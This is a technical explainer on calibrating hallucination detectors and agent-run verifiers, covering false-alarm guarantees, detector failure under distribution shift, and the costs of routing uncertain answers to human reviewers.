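E-valuator, a method from Sadhuka and colleagues, caps false alarms over an agent's whole run. A second model, called a verifier, scores the agent's progress after each step. The method records the highest level of suspicion reached in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from those maximums. A new run that succeeds is then unlikely to cross the threshold at any point, however long it lasts. "Success" means a correct final output, so the method covers every cause of a wrong result, including hallucination.

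The suspicion measure after step t is a ratio:

M_t = probability of the scores so far among failed runs / probability of the scores so far among successful runs

The method fits a simple statistical model to estimate this ratio from part of the calibration data, and uses the rest to set the threshold. The false positive rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, which means 59 runs if both α and δ are 5%. With fewer, the method never stops a run.

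On HotpotQA, with false alarms capped at 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. The verifier's raw score caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones, which is above the cap. When the raw score's threshold was set as carefully as E-valuator's, it stopped only 12% of successful runs but caught only 36% of failing ones. Much of E-valuator's advantage therefore comes from using the whole sequence of scores.

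A cap of 40% is very loose, and stopping good runs can reduce the number of problems an agent solves. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator cut the text the agent generated by 16%, but the share of problems the agent solved fell from 57% to 49%.

### When questions, models or topics change

All these guarantees depend on new answers resembling the calibration set. Suppose an owner sets a 5% cap using correct answers with normally distributed scores, and users then ask about a subject on which correct answers score one standard deviation higher. The detector will flag 26% of those correct answers. Bista and colleagues give a general limit of α + ε on the false positive rate, where ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of correct answers before and after the change (the largest difference in the probability of any event). An owner rarely knows ε in advance.

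A cap on false alarms can also hold overall but fail for some users. If a detector flags 1% of correct trivia answers and 9% of correct mathematics answers, and the two are equally common, the overall rate is 5%, but users who ask only mathematics questions face a rate of 9%. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) make this criticism of single thresholds in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* and propose a threshold that varies with the features of the question.

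Detectors that read a model's internal states may fail more completely. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined why such detectors scored well on RAGTruth, which mixes question answering, summaries and descriptions written from data. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the other responses. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 of ReDeEP, a leading detector. The detectors may therefore have learned to recognize the type of task rather than hallucinations.

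The researchers then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA, a neural network probe | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Thresholds set on RAGTruth did not work on SQuAD. When trained on all three RAGTruth tasks, SAPLMA caught every hallucination on SQuAD, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 99% of correct answers. When trained only on the question answering task, it caught 0.5% of hallucinations.

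Recalibrating on correct answers from SQuAD would restore a 5% cap on false alarms, but it wouldn't improve how well the detector's scores separate hallucinations from correct answers. If the scores no longer separate the two, a detector that flags 5% of correct answers will catch about 5% of hallucinations. Monitoring only false alarms wouldn't reveal this problem.

Li and colleagues calibrated on a mixture of two question sets and found that sensitivity on each barely changed. But they measured sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold set on the mixture would have kept the false positive rate to 10% on each set.

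Bista and colleagues recommend collecting and scoring a fresh calibration set after every update to the detector. A fresh set is also needed after an update to the model that writes the answers, since that can change how correct answers score. Answers that users confirmed as correct may come from easier questions than average, which would set the threshold too low for harder ones. Hallucinations mislabelled as correct can set it too high. If five of the 99 "correct" answers are really hallucinations with very high scores, a new answer must outscore at least one of them before the detector flags it.

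### Sending uncertain answers to a person

A system doesn't have to choose between releasing an answer and blocking it. It can send doubtful answers to a person, which requires two thresholds. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest policy is to

- release the answer if p < R / C_M
- block it if p > 1 − R / C_F
- send it for review otherwise.

Suppose a miss costs $90, blocking a correct answer costs $10 and a review costs $2. The system should release answers with less than a 2.2% chance of being hallucinated, block those above 80%, and have a person check the rest. Review stops being worthwhile once it costs $9. The system would then use a single threshold of 10%, where releasing and blocking an answer each have an expected cost of $9.

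Conformal p-values can define the boundaries too. Bista and colleagues release emails with a p-value above 10%, send those between 1% and 10% to an analyst and those between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist, and block the rest automatically. At most 10% of legitimate emails should be held back, and at most 0.5% should be blocked without human review.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 500 are hallucinated, and uses the better detector from the worked example. The upper threshold flags 1% of correct answers and 57% of hallucinations, and the lower one flags 10% of correct answers and 89% of hallucinations. The scores of 855 correct answers and 159 hallucinations fall between the two thresholds. At five minutes each, reviewing these 1,014 answers takes about 85 hours a day, or the work of 11 people.

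| Policy | Answers reviewed | Correct answers blocked | Hallucinations released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything above the lower threshold | 0 | 950 | 56 |
| Block only what is above the upper threshold | 0 | 95 | 215 |
| Review the answers in between, with perfect reviewers | 1,014 | 95 | 56 |
| Review the answers in between, with fallible reviewers | 1,014 | 257 | 112 |

Perfect reviewers would combine the few false alarms of the upper threshold with the few misses of the lower one. The last row assumes reviewers with 65% sensitivity and 81% specificity, the approximate rates estimated earlier for one TRIVIA+ annotator scored against another. Compared with perfect reviewers, they would release twice as many hallucinations and block nearly three times as many correct answers. Real reviewers might do better with more time or clearer rules, but they would receive the answers that were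 hardest for the detector to classify, and many of these may be hard for people too. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, accordingly treats human review as part of the system under test.

The owner can reduce reviewing time by letting more hallucinations through. Raising the lower threshold until it flags only 5% of correct answers would halve the queue to 497 answers and save 43 hours a day. If reviewers made no mistakes, 98 hallucinations would get through instead of 56, about one more for each hour saved.

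Another model can check some of the doubtful cases first. Liu and colleagues took the answers their best decision model was least confident about and passed them to a second model, then to a third. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of five kinds of hallucination, but they used the test data to choose how many answers to pass on, which inflates the gain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge search for evidence before it abstains, and limits the share of errors among the verdicts it keeps. Neither approach helps with a judge's confident mistakes, because those never reach the second check.
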